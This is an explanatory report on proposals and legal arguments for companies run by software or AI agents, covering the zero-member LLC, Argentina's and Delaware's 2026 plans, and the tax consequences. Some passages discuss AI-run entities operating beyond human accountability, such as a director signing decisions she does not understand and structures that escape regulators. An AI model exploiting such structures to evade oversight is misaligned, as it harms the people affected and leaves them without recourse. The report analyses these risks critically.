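Suppose the software sells online storage. It takes payment from customers, rents disk space from larger providers and adjusts its prices to cover the cost. The founder can rewrite the agreement and take the profits until she withdraws, after which nobody can. A departing member ordinarily keeps the right to any payouts, so she would also have to give that up for the company to have no human beneficiary.

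Even unintelligent software, such as a fixed formula, would do. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the observation that Bitcoin lets a program hold and spend money without a bank account. An LLC would also let the program own a building or sue a supplier who failed to deliver.

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, suggests that a wealthy founder who does not trust future trustees to preserve a digital archive forever might build a business to do it and then give the business away. Others might do the same to create a service that charges only what it costs to run.

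### The rule on companies without members

The main legal obstacle is that an LLC with no members ordinarily dissolves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, this happens after 90 consecutive days without members. The delay allows for ordinary gaps, such as when the last surviving parent in a family company dies before the children have decided whether to join.

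Bayern argues that founders can waive this rule. The model act lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company for illegality or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. An agreement could therefore provide that the company continues indefinitely without members.

Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding a member. New York allows 180 days or any other period set in the operating agreement, an option Bayern emphasises in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019).

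The New York provision supports Bayern's argument less than this suggests, because the period is a deadline for the last member's legal representative to agree to continue the company and bring in a new member. Delaware's statute works similarly. If an agreement set the period at 500 years, the company would in theory spend 500 years waiting for a replacement, and a judge could easily decide that the legislature had not meant to allow that. The model act supports Bayern's argument better because its time limit depends only on how many days the company has had no members.

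Dissolution also does not end a company at once. The company first winds up its affairs by collecting what it is owed, selling its assets and paying its debts. This can take years, and Bayern thinks software could control the company throughout. But winding up is meant to finish a company's business, so it is a poor basis for running a new one.

### Companies that own each other

Bayern describes a variant that avoids the 90-day rule. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that hands control to software. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraws from both. Each LLC still has a member, because a company can be a member of an LLC.

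Corporation statutes restrict cross-ownership. In Delaware, for example, if one corporation controls another, any shares the second holds in the first carry no vote. LLC statutes usually have no such restriction. Two LLCs that own each other literally meet the requirement to have a member, but a judge who thinks the requirement exists to keep a human involved would object to two companies with no humans just as much as to one.

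A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members who barely know one another, in which any new decision needs the agreement of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything. More realistically, four supporters of the project could stay on as members, require unanimity before anyone overrides the software, and promise one another not to interfere. This arrangement doesn't depend on any disputed reading of the dissolution rule, but a court can order the four members to act, and they could agree to take the company's money.

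### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the zero-member LLC would fail in court, partly because of how statutes define an LLC. New York's statute defines it as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also points out that the statutes have members or managers run the company, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her".

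Bayern answers these points well. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute provides for an LLC that has temporarily lost all its members. The model act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still fits the definition. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the words "him or her".

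Scherer's more serious objection is that the result is absurd. Legislators wrote these rules for human businesses, and courts try to avoid readings that no legislature could have intended. The provisions for memberless companies were meant to cover short periods when a company has no members, and "shelf" companies, which lawyers form in advance and keep until clients need them. Bayern acknowledges that both cases differ from a company run permanently by software.

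Bayern replies that a judge would face the question in a particular dispute, probably long after the founder had gone. Suppose a software-run LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn who controls the owner and sue. He doubts they would have a legal claim. It is also unclear what a court would do with the house if it declared the company dissolved.

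The example favours Bayern because the company has harmed nobody. A court seems more likely to encounter such a company after a fraud or an unpaid debt, when a victim wants compensation or the state's attorney general wants the company closed. A judge would then have a practical reason to reject the structure or look for the founder. Bayern wrote in 2014 that someone who sets an unreasonably dangerous system in motion could be liable for negligence, and that an LLC would not shield its creator from that liability.

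The two disagree less about practice. Scherer seems to accept that software could effectively control an LLC whose human members cooperated.

### Agency law

A company normally acts through agents. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, explains that American agency law requires both the agent and the principal (the one the agent acts for) to be persons. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of this law, says that a computer program can be neither, and treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If the software cannot be the company's agent and no human is, it is unclear who could sign a lease for the company.

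The software probably does not need to be an agent. A vending machine is not an agent either, but its sales bind its owner. Here the user of the software would be the LLC, which is a legal person. But a human normally decides to use a tool, and here the founder decided once, before leaving. That decision is probably enough for routine storage contracts, but it is less convincing for an unusual deal ten years later that the founder never imagined.

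Powell thinks the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons in agency law, or at least recognise the companies they control. The Restatement leaves some room for this by describing programs as instruments only "at present".

Administrative rules may be a greater obstacle. Delaware requires each LLC to give its registered agent, who receives legal papers for the company, the contact details of a human authorised to receive messages. A company normally cannot appear in an American federal court without a lawyer. Before leaving, the founder can pay people to serve as the contact and the lawyer. The US tax authority's requirement is harder to meet. A company applying for a taxpayer number must ordinarily name an individual who controls it and report any later change, but no individual controls the company after the founder leaves.

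### Points no court has decided

Several parts of the construction remain untested:

- whether an operating agreement can waive the 90-day rule permanently
- whether two LLCs that own only each other satisfy a requirement to have members
- whether an agreement to follow software is definite enough to enforce
- who, apart from the state, could ask a court to dissolve the company.

Bayern thinks that one favourable state would be enough, because other states would follow its law under the internal affairs doctrine. The scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay take the same view in Technical.ly's *AIs could soon run businesses*, but add that courts could still order such a company to pay damages or stop what it was doing.

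Bayern also argues that nobody could reliably prevent these companies. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders would rarely find out, and a founder could invent a member. He may be right, but a company with an invented member relies on a false statement, so it is not an example of lawful conduct.

### What other legal forms require

| Legal form | Who must direct it | Owners | Other requirement |
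|---|---|---|---|
| US corporation | Human directors | Shareholders | Registered agent |
| US LLC | Members or managers, who may be companies | At least one member, apart from permitted gaps | Registered agent |
| British private company | At least one human director | At least one member | Registered office in the UK |
| British limited liability partnership | Its members, who may be companies | At least two members | Registered office in the UK |
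| German GmbH (private company) | Human managing directors | At least one shareholder | Business address in Germany |
| Swiss company | Human directors or managing officers | At least one shareholder | A representative who lives in Switzerland |
| Swiss foundation | Human board, normally at least three people | None | Permanent government supervision |
| Cayman foundation company | Directors, who may be companies | None required | Licensed local secretary; a supervisor if it has no members |

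In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, Rhee (2024) proposes keeping the American distinction between corporations and other firms. If a future AI system became a legal person, he would let it manage an LLC or partnership but not a corporation, because corporations can do more damage to society. He would also require federal registration, minimum capital and rules for removing AI managers.

The British limited liability partnership is the closest European equivalent of Bayern's LLC. Two companies could form one and agree to adopt software's decisions as the partnership's own. Bayern and colleagues consider the case where both companies then withdraw at the same moment. No rule would end the partnership automatically, but a creditor could ask a court to wind it up. Nobody would be left to sign the accounts, so the registrar would eventually remove the partnership from the register.

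German scholars have debated companies without shareholders since 1915. One can arise by accident, for example when a sole shareholder dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. The prevailing view is that such a company may exist only until someone dissolves it. One objection is that it has no body able to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could make the decisions, but the company would still need a human managing director.

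Having a human director does not guarantee that a human makes the company's decisions. Swiss directors may delegate day-to-day management, and are then normally liable only if they chose, instructed or monitored the managers badly. Bayern and colleagues warn that a Swiss court might not extend this protection to directors who delegate to software, and could hold them liable for the software's decisions as if they had made those decisions themselves. That risk gives directors a reason to monitor the software, but shareholders could remove much of this incentive by promising to cover the directors' losses.

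### Ownerless foundations

A foundation has no owners by design, so its founder does not need to get around the dissolution rule. A Swiss foundation must serve a purpose that benefits someone. A digital archive for the public would qualify, but a foundation that existed only to keep its own software running might not. The foundation would also still have a human board and a supervising authority.

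The Cayman Islands created a more flexible form, the foundation company, in 2017. It can continue to exist after losing all its members if its constitution allows this and it has a supervisor, who may attend and vote at general meetings. Many cryptocurrency projects use a foundation company to hold assets and sign contracts for a group of token holders. If the constitution can require the directors to carry out the token holders' votes, it could presumably require them to carry out software's decisions too.

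This is probably a more practical route than Bayern's, since the statute plainly permits a company without owners. It also keeps the secretary within reach of the local authorities, because the secretary must hold a Cayman licence or be otherwise permitted to provide company management services there, and could lose that permission for ignoring the money-laundering rules.

### State bans on AI personhood

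At least three US states have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho's, in force since July 2022, bars granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants, animals and certain other things. The other exclusions suggest that legislators were at least as worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses the Idaho and Utah laws in connection with a view that ties personhood to genetics.

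None of the three laws would clearly stop Bayern's construction, because the legal person in it is the LLC. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations, so an LLC there remains a person whatever controls it. The laws might help Scherer's side indirectly. A judge in Utah could cite the state's ban as evidence that the legislature did not want AI systems to gain the abilities of a legal person through a company.

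An Ohio bill introduced in September 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from serving as a director, officer or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role. It would also bar them from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts. The bill was still in committee at the end of 2025, and it will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before its session ends in December 2026. A Missouri bill with similar aims, introduced in 2025, did not pass that year.

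The Ohio bill might apply to a zero-member LLC. Bayern's operating agreement gives the software no title, but a court could decide that software which makes every decision serves in a role similar to a manager's. The founder could try to avoid this by forming the company in Virginia, since Ohio courts would ordinarily apply Virginia law to its management. The bill's ban on AI owning property would be harder to avoid, because Ohio law governs land in Ohio whoever owns it. The ban could also affect ordinary businesses, such as an investment firm that lets a program trade from its account. The bill attributes property associated with an AI system to the people or "legally recognized organizations" responsible for it, and a zero-member LLC could claim to be one of those organisations.

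## Which governments want to host AI-run companies?

In 2026, Argentina's government and officials in Delaware each proposed a type of company run by an AI system. Neither legislature had passed a plan by late November. Both plans are meant to attract business, as the law professor Lynn LoPucki had predicted. Contrary to what LoPucki expected, both also keep a human or an ordinary company answerable for what the AI system does.

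### LoPucki's argument

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that it is virtually impossible for any government to regulate software's control of companies. He started from Bayern's zero-member LLC and worried most about crime, because a company that consists of software has no body to imprison and can copy itself. His argument has four premises:

1. Algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries.
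2. Entities can move to another jurisdiction's law quickly and easily.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the entities they charter.
4. Jurisdictions compete for charters, so a rule requiring a human would drive entities elsewhere.

If Ohio required a human to control every company it chartered, the internal affairs doctrine would let a founder who wanted software in charge register in Nevada instead. Ohio would lose a fee and gain nothing. LoPucki thinks companies that can choose their regulator will race "to no meaningful regulation at all", rather than to the top or the bottom. He also thinks people who debate this race usually overlook outsiders. Company law affects them too, because it determines who may control an entity and what the public can learn about it.

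The first premise is too strong, since several countries require a human director or manager, though that person may do very little. The second is true of American states but less so of the EU, where a company needs a certificate to move its charter. The third still holds well for the United States, which no longer requires ownership reports from companies formed there. The fourth is a prediction about what legislatures will do, and several have since had a chance to act as predicted.

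### Statutes for blockchain organisations

The earliest evidence comes from laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of Ooki DAO, for example, risked personal liability because it had no charter. Five jurisdictions offered DAOs a legal form between 2018 and 2023. Several of these laws give a management role to smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain.

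| Jurisdiction | Year passed | What the law allows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 2018 | An LLC that governs itself wholly or partly through a blockchain | An operating agreement that sets out voting and security procedures |
| Wyoming | 2021 | An LLC that smart contracts manage | In the original law, smart contracts that can be updated |
| Tennessee | 2022 | An LLC that its members or smart contracts manage | A registered agent |
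| Marshall Islands | 2022 | A DAO company, for profit or not | A local registered agent; identification of large holders |
| Utah | 2023 | Limited liability for a DAO that is not an LLC | Open-source software; a registered agent |

These laws give LoPucki some support, since legislators in small jurisdictions were willing to let software manage a company in the hope of attracting a new industry. But the laws are written for DAOs with voting members, and the non-profit form that Wyoming added in 2024 requires at least 100 of them. Utah banned legal personhood for AI only a year after passing its DAO law, so its legislators evidently saw DAOs and AI personhood as separate matters.

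The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk has called this competition a race without a cause. That seems fair, because a DAO could already form an ordinary LLC and write its voting system into the operating agreement. Reliable counts of registrations are scarce, but none of the five has attracted anything like Delaware's business in ordinary companies. Many cryptocurrency projects chose Cayman foundation companies instead. A permissive statute attracts few firms if they can get most of what they want elsewhere.

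### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 general companies law. In June President Javier Milei promoted one part of the bill in the *Financial Times* as a "non-human corporation", in which AI agents or robots would exercise independent judgement. His office told CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, that it wanted to make Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction" for automated companies. No company had yet promised to invest because of the bill.

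Press accounts disagree about how many humans such a company would need. The lawyers CNA interviewed said it must have a human administrator to oversee its operations. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes human shareholders as optional. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text allowed AI agents to replace humans on the board.

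Some of this disagreement comes from confusing workers, owners and managers. Under the original definition, as reported by iProfesional, an automated company can pursue its purpose through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without employees or other human resources for its "ordinary operation". That wording removes the need for staff but not for an administrator. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, compared automated companies to existing supermarkets without cashiers, which still have directors.

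The dispute over the board is harder to settle because the original bill was probably unclear about whether administrators had to be human. CNA reports that administrators who use AI to make decisions must still supervise the outcome, which implies that they are human. But if the bill had plainly required this, the government would have had little reason to promise an amendment on the point, as it later did. Either way, the bill was less radical than Milei's phrase suggests, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI system.

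The bill also covers DAOs, and it more clearly requires humans for them. The Next Web, relying on legal analyses of the draft, reports that a DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. Token users would have to identify themselves. A former president of Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that this would deter an industry built around anonymity. The office of Argentina's president replied that anonymous DAOs could keep operating outside the regime, without its benefits.

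### Objections in the Argentine Senate

The automated company would pay for any damage its AI systems caused, but only out of its own assets. The Buenos Aires researchers warned that if the people behind a company are too insulated from the consequences of its decisions, they may supervise it less. They also noted that nobody can yet guarantee an AI system will follow its instructions in every situation. Controls designed for people are also harder to apply, they added, because many copies of one system can run at once.

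The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar objection about accountability. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire. Milei answered that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named entity to pursue. A named entity is easier to sue than anonymous software, but suing it does little for victims if it has no money.

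Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The senate of Corrientes province was instead concerned that the bill might take powers that the constitution leaves to the provinces (Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes, *Resolución Nº 14*).

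The bill then stalled until 11 August, when the government's senators revived the committee debate, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*. That month their leader, Patricia Bullrich, announced that they would seek to amend the bill to require automated companies to have responsible humans. A separate bill in the lower house covers the same kinds of company and has "human responsibility" in its title (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*).

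The Senate does not appear to have voted on the government's bill before its last ordinary session of the year ended in late November. Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* explains that the ordinary period closes on 30 November and that the executive decides what Congress may consider in any extraordinary session after that. Milei could therefore still put the bill on the agenda before ordinary sessions resume in March 2027.

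### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's plan began when Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution on 23 July 2025 (Delaware Governor's Office, *Legislative Advisory #20*, 2025). The resolution directed the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules, for businesses that use AI agents. One state senator said this would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News.

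The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent manages. The AI would legally be the company's agent, a status that American agency law currently denies to software. Courts would presume that the AI intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, so they would not have to decide whether software can have intentions. Nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature by 19 November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

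**Ownership.** An AIC has exactly one member. In the sandbox, the member must be an entity organised in Delaware, and an AIC cannot be the member of another AIC. If the AIC loses its member, it must dissolve, and the operating agreement cannot waive this rule. Bayern's zero-member construction would therefore fail under this statute. The member must name a human contact, but the draft does not expressly require the member to have a human owner.

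The member must put in enough cash to meet a minimum that the Secretary of State sets; the draft gives no figure. The AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by at least that minimum, and it must hold the same amount in cash or cash equivalents. An ordinary Delaware LLC has no minimum capital requirement.

The AI agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. State officials can inspect the records, but the public generally cannot, because the draft exempts material submitted to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law.

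A committee with ten voting members decides who may take part. It includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, and nobody can appeal its decision. The Chief Justice's role is awkward because the Court of Chancery would hear disputes about an AIC's transactions, and the Supreme Court reviews that court's decisions. Spotlight Delaware reported that applicants may ask for exemption from any Delaware regulation, but under the draft, the agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection law always apply. Applicants must swear that they can shut down their AI agent.

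**Permitted business.** Under Delaware's draft, an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) may conduct any lawful business except banking. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering financial services, but the draft excludes only "the business of banking", so an investment or payments firm might qualify. The draft also limits tests to transactions with entities, a term it defines to exclude individuals, so an AIC could apparently sell scheduling software to a clinic but not health advice to its patients.

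Accounts of the time limits differ because the draft has three of them.

| What ends | Length | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox | 30 months | When the law is put into operation, at most six months after enactment |
| Each company's test | 24 months | When the company receives its registration number |
| The whole act | 36 months | Enactment |

WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* says organisations have 30 months to apply. In the draft, the sandbox itself lasts 30 months, and the committee sets the application deadline. A company that registered more than six months after the sandbox opened might not get its full 24 months.

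### The liability shield

The draft protects an AIC's member more than limited liability protects the owners of an ordinary LLC. Because American law treats software as its user's instrument, a victim could argue that the owner was acting through the AI system. The draft rules out this argument if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. The member is still liable for using the company to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law, including violations it should have recognised. It is also liable if it lets the company do business it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

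Suppose an AIC manages deliveries for hospitals and has $400,000, which meets the capital rules. Its AI agent sends a shipment to the wrong warehouse and ruins $3 million of vaccines. The hospital can claim the $400,000, but the draft does not make clear whether it can get the rest from the member. Under one section, the member does not owe the AIC's debts. Another requires the member to add whatever money is needed to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second section would make the member add enough to cover the whole loss, leaving the member very little protection from liability. The drafters presumably did not intend this.

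Most critics assume the shield would work. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" with no good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an*. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea a solution in search of a problem, much as Blaszczyk said of the DAO laws.

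### Who is behind the Delaware plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main public case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which sells AI for legal and compliance work, and argued in 2023 that several states' laws might already let an AI system run a company. He and Patibanda-Sanchez claim that if the United States doesn't offer AI-run businesses a careful and accountable home, the activity "will migrate offshore" and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

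They offer no evidence of such migration, and the argument doesn't fit the firms that worry people most. A founder who wants anonymity would not choose a company that must log every action and open its records to the state. The AIC is more likely to appeal to firms that would have stayed in the United States anyway and want more certainty about their liability.

Norm Ai also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells compliance software and could profit from a type of business that needs a lot of it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the company as leading a public-private partnership to develop the framework. Delaware Public Media reports that Delaware paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee responsible for the sandbox, started an AI consulting business in 2025 with another subcommittee member. None of this shows that anyone acted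 improperly, but several of the people shaping the rules might profit from them.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for all documents about the plan by 9 November (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). He was concerned that the plan could protect AI companies and their investors "from responsibility for reckless harmful actions". Meyer dismissed the letter as electioneering. Frank Burns, a Democrat in Delaware's legislature, shares some of Comer's doubts and sees the AIC as a way to earn more from the charter business by selling a liability shield.

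The direct revenue would be small. An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 of them would add only about half a percent to what the Division of Corporations collects. But if AI-run companies became common, Delaware would have reason to want them to register there from the start, as most large American companies already do.

### How far the two plans support LoPucki

LoPucki was right that governments would compete to host these companies. Milei's office and Delaware's legislators both described their plans as efforts to compete for them, and the investor Mark Cuban had urged state governors to let AI agents incorporate because "first to market makes a killing".

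The plans themselves fit his argument less well. If competition defeated every rule that requires a human, Delaware would have no reason to demand capital, signed records and a committee's approval, none of which it asks of an ordinary LLC. Argentina's government promised to strengthen human responsibility while it was still promoting the bill to investors. This is probably because legislators answer to more people than those who buy charters. Argentina's governing party needed other senators' support, and Delaware has to consider Congress, which could take over company law altogether. Burns identified such a takeover as the threat that could end Delaware's charter business.

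Still, LoPucki's argument holds if even one jurisdiction is permissive, so two cautious ones don't refute it. The AIC is also optional, so a founder who dislikes its conditions can still form an ordinary Delaware LLC for $300 a year, remain its member and let software make every decision. That founder would not need anyone's permission, but would have less protection if the software caused harm.

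The requirements for human involvement could also weaken later. Delaware's act would expire after three years unless the legislature extended it, and by then legislators would know whether firms had found the capital rules too expensive. Texas and Utah already have programmes that let businesses experiment with AI under special rules. If one of them allowed AI-run companies without minimum capital or a responsible member, and Delaware then dropped its own requirements to compete, LoPucki's fourth premise would look much stronger.

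## What could an AI-run entity do that a human-run firm cannot?

Unlike a human-run firm, an AI-run entity could operate without any place from which people manage it, and it could review its legal structure every day at little cost. An ordinary LLC run by software would have both advantages even without the plans in Delaware and Argentina. It is much less certain that today's AI systems could use these advantages well.

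### Frictions that keep firms in place

One reason firms do not engage in more arbitrage is that moving is troublesome for the people in them.

| Friction | Effect of an AI manager |
|---|---|
| Managers' homes and families | Removed |
| Managers' fear of disgrace, disqualification or prison | Removed, unless a human director signs |
| Staff | Removed in a pure software business; mostly unchanged in a shop or clinic |
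| Advisers' fees | Lower, though a bank or buyer may still want an opinion from a lawyer it can sue |
| Slow decisions | Faster inside the firm; registries, courts and shareholder votes take as long as before |
| Reputation with customers and banks | Unchanged |
| Owners' homes | Unchanged, unless the entity is ownerless |

The fall in advisers' fees could have the widest effect, because arbitrage pays only if the saving exceeds the cost of arranging it. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour, and that an expert needed at least nine hours to write out and verify each known tax strategy for the study. A structure that saves $5,000 a year may become worth setting up if $200 of computing can replace $40,000 of advice. Small firms could then use methods that only large groups can afford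 today. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to reduce transaction frictions substantially, although they are discussing shopping and price comparison rather than legal structures.

### Halyard with an AI manager

Suppose Halyard, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm, puts an AI system in charge. Its charter, servers and customers stay where they were, and one human director in Singapore signs whatever the system produces. Halyard keeps its reserves in a Swiss bank and a few days' takings in a German one. Twenty investors in different countries own 5 percent each, so none of them crosses the 25 percent threshold at which registers usually record a beneficial owner. Halyard declares all of this wherever the law requires.

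| Connecting factor | Place | What the authorities can do | What they ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | British Virgin Islands | Strike the company off; demand records from its local agent | The director's name and little about the business |
| Human director | Singapore | Summon her; tax the company if she controls it there | Signed resolutions |
| Hosting | Iceland | Search or disconnect the servers with a court order | A customer of a data centre |
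| Reserves | Switzerland | Freeze the account | Payments in and out |
| Customers | Germany | Collect value added tax; enforce consumer law; seize the takings; restrict sales | German sales and complaints |

Now suppose the system drops an older version of the software because supporting it costs more than it earns. It gives customers the 60 days' notice their contracts require, and 30,000 small firms have to move their accounts in the middle of tax season. None of this breaks the law. German officials want to know whether the system is likely to do the same to other customers, but the director does not know why it made the decision. The records are in Iceland, where the police have no ground for a search because nobody suspects a crime. The Swiss and British Virgin Islands authorities have no reason to ask about the product.

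A human-run Halyard could spread itself across the same five places and make the same decision. But a manager would know the reasons for it, and officials could question her or appeal to her concern for her reputation. BCCI's supervisors also saw only parts of the bank, but its managers were hiding fraud, while nobody at Halyard is hiding anything. Germany has the most leverage over Halyard, because Halyard can replace its director, host and bank more easily than its customers.

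### Residence tests

Tests of tax residence that depend on where people manage a company give strange results when no person manages it. In the classic English judgment, quoted by Bloomberg Tax, the court reasoned that "A company cannot eat or sleep, but it can keep house and do business", and placed a company's residence where its central management and control "actually abides". Carey Olsen's *Tax residency, corporate governance and directors’ decision-making* explains that this is usually where the board makes decisions, but that it is a question of fact.

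British courts look at where a company's decisions are actually made. S&W's *Location, location, location* describes a recent ruling on a company registered in Bermuda, where its directors lived. A family trust owned the company, and the man who had set up the trust lived in the UK. After a review of 20,148 pages of correspondence, the tribunal concluded that the directors' role was largely a formality and that the real decisions came from the UK. It held that the company had been resident in the UK for almost 20 years.

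A director can follow someone else's wishes and still be the one who decides. In *Laerstate*, another British case, the tribunal had to determine whether a director had simply acted on the instructions he received or had considered their merits with at least the minimum information he needed (SAIT (2016)). If Halyard's director reads the AI system's proposals and sometimes rejects them, Halyard is probably resident in Singapore. If she signs without reading, a court using the British approach would look for the real decision-maker and find that it was the AI system.

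The court could then choose among several poor answers. It could treat Iceland as the place of management because the servers are there, although Halyard could switch data centres overnight. It could look to whoever wrote the system's instructions, but they may have given one general order years ago. It could fall back on the director because she is the only human with legal authority, but that would mean relying on the same formality that the tribunal rejected in the Bermuda case. Or it could find that nobody manages Halyard anywhere, which would leave the company resident nowhere, as Apple's two Irish companies were.

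An American charter would avoid the problem, since the United States bases a company's tax residence only on where it is incorporated. Being tax-resident nowhere can also cause trouble for Halyard. Since 2019 the British Virgin Islands has required companies in certain businesses, including those that hold intellectual property, to have local management, staff and premises unless they are tax-resident elsewhere. Halyard may therefore need a director who actually makes decisions in Singapore.

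Newer treaties let tax authorities agree on where a company is resident. This works better for companies run by software, because officials can weigh other facts when there is no boardroom to find. The OECD adopted this approach in its 2017 model treaty, but *Place of Effective Management as a Treaty Tie-breaker Rule* criticises it for adding uncertainty and administrative work. This approach also doesn't address companies that no country claims as resident.

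The rules on permanent establishment also depend on where people work. In November 2025 the OECD (2025) revised its commentary to clarify when a worker's home counts as her employer's place of business. A bookkeeper who works from home in Lyon might give a foreign firm a taxable presence in France, but an AI agent that does the same work for the same French clients from a server abroad would not.

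### Payroll and common ownership

The 15 percent minimum tax includes a deduction for local payroll and tangible assets. Suppose two subsidiaries each make $80 million in a country with no corporate tax. One pays its staff $20 million, and the other is run by AI and has no staff. At the 2026 rate, the first deducts $1.88 million for payroll, which saves it $282,000 in tax. The second has no payroll to deduct, so the rule slightly penalises AI management. The AI-run subsidiary could recover most of the difference by owning $20 million of servers in that country instead of renting them.

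The backstop has a bigger problem because it divides uncollected tax among the countries that apply it, according to the group's employees and tangible assets in each. If an AI-run group had neither in any of those countries, every country's share would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In practice, the group might not have a subsidiary there to tax.

Some rules also assume that related businesses have a common owner. The minimum tax applies to groups with at least €750 million in revenue, and accounting rules generally define a group by whether one entity controls the others. Suppose eight foundations each run a copy of the same AI system and each has €100 million in revenue. Their combined €800 million would bring them within the tax if one parent controlled them, but without a parent, each is a separate business well below the threshold, even though identical software makes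 all their decisions.

Britain similarly divides the profit limits for its lower small-company tax rate among companies under the same control. Ten UK-resident companies with profits of £50,000 each would owe £125,000 in total if one person controlled them all, and £95,000 if they had no common controller. Human owners who split a business usually want to keep control of the parts and receive their profits, and tax authorities use those ties to connect the companies. Ownerless entities would have no such ties, although a court might decide that the founder or the software's supplier was in control.

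### Tests of tax planning by models

Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave AI models the relevant American legal texts, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, all taken from 36 known strategies for reducing tax. When the researchers blanked out one step of a strategy, the best models supplied an equivalent step slightly more than half the time. When the models had to produce a whole strategy, a human expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview worked, as did 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

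One of o1-preview's tax strategies appears to be new. The taxpayer holds a large share of a fund when the fund books a loss and a much smaller share when it books the matching gain. The researchers found no earlier record of the strategy, but tax advisers keep their plans secret, so someone may have used it privately.

The models were worse at recognising bad strategies. The researchers altered each of the 36 strategies so that it would definitely fail, then asked the models whether it was viable, meaning arguable enough that a taxpayer who disclosed it might avoid penalties. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the altered strategies, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. This is a serious weakness in a manager that is supposed to stay within the law. No model called any of them legally correct, but that result means little because the researchers had rewritten the alterations until none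 did.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are better at related tasks. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 with web search got 66 percent of American test tax returns exactly right. When GPT-6 then wrote a program for the tax forms, tested it on worked examples and fixed the errors, the program got every unseen test return right. This suggests that an AI-run firm could do its tax arithmetic reliably if it had good examples to check against, but a novel cross-border structure would have none.

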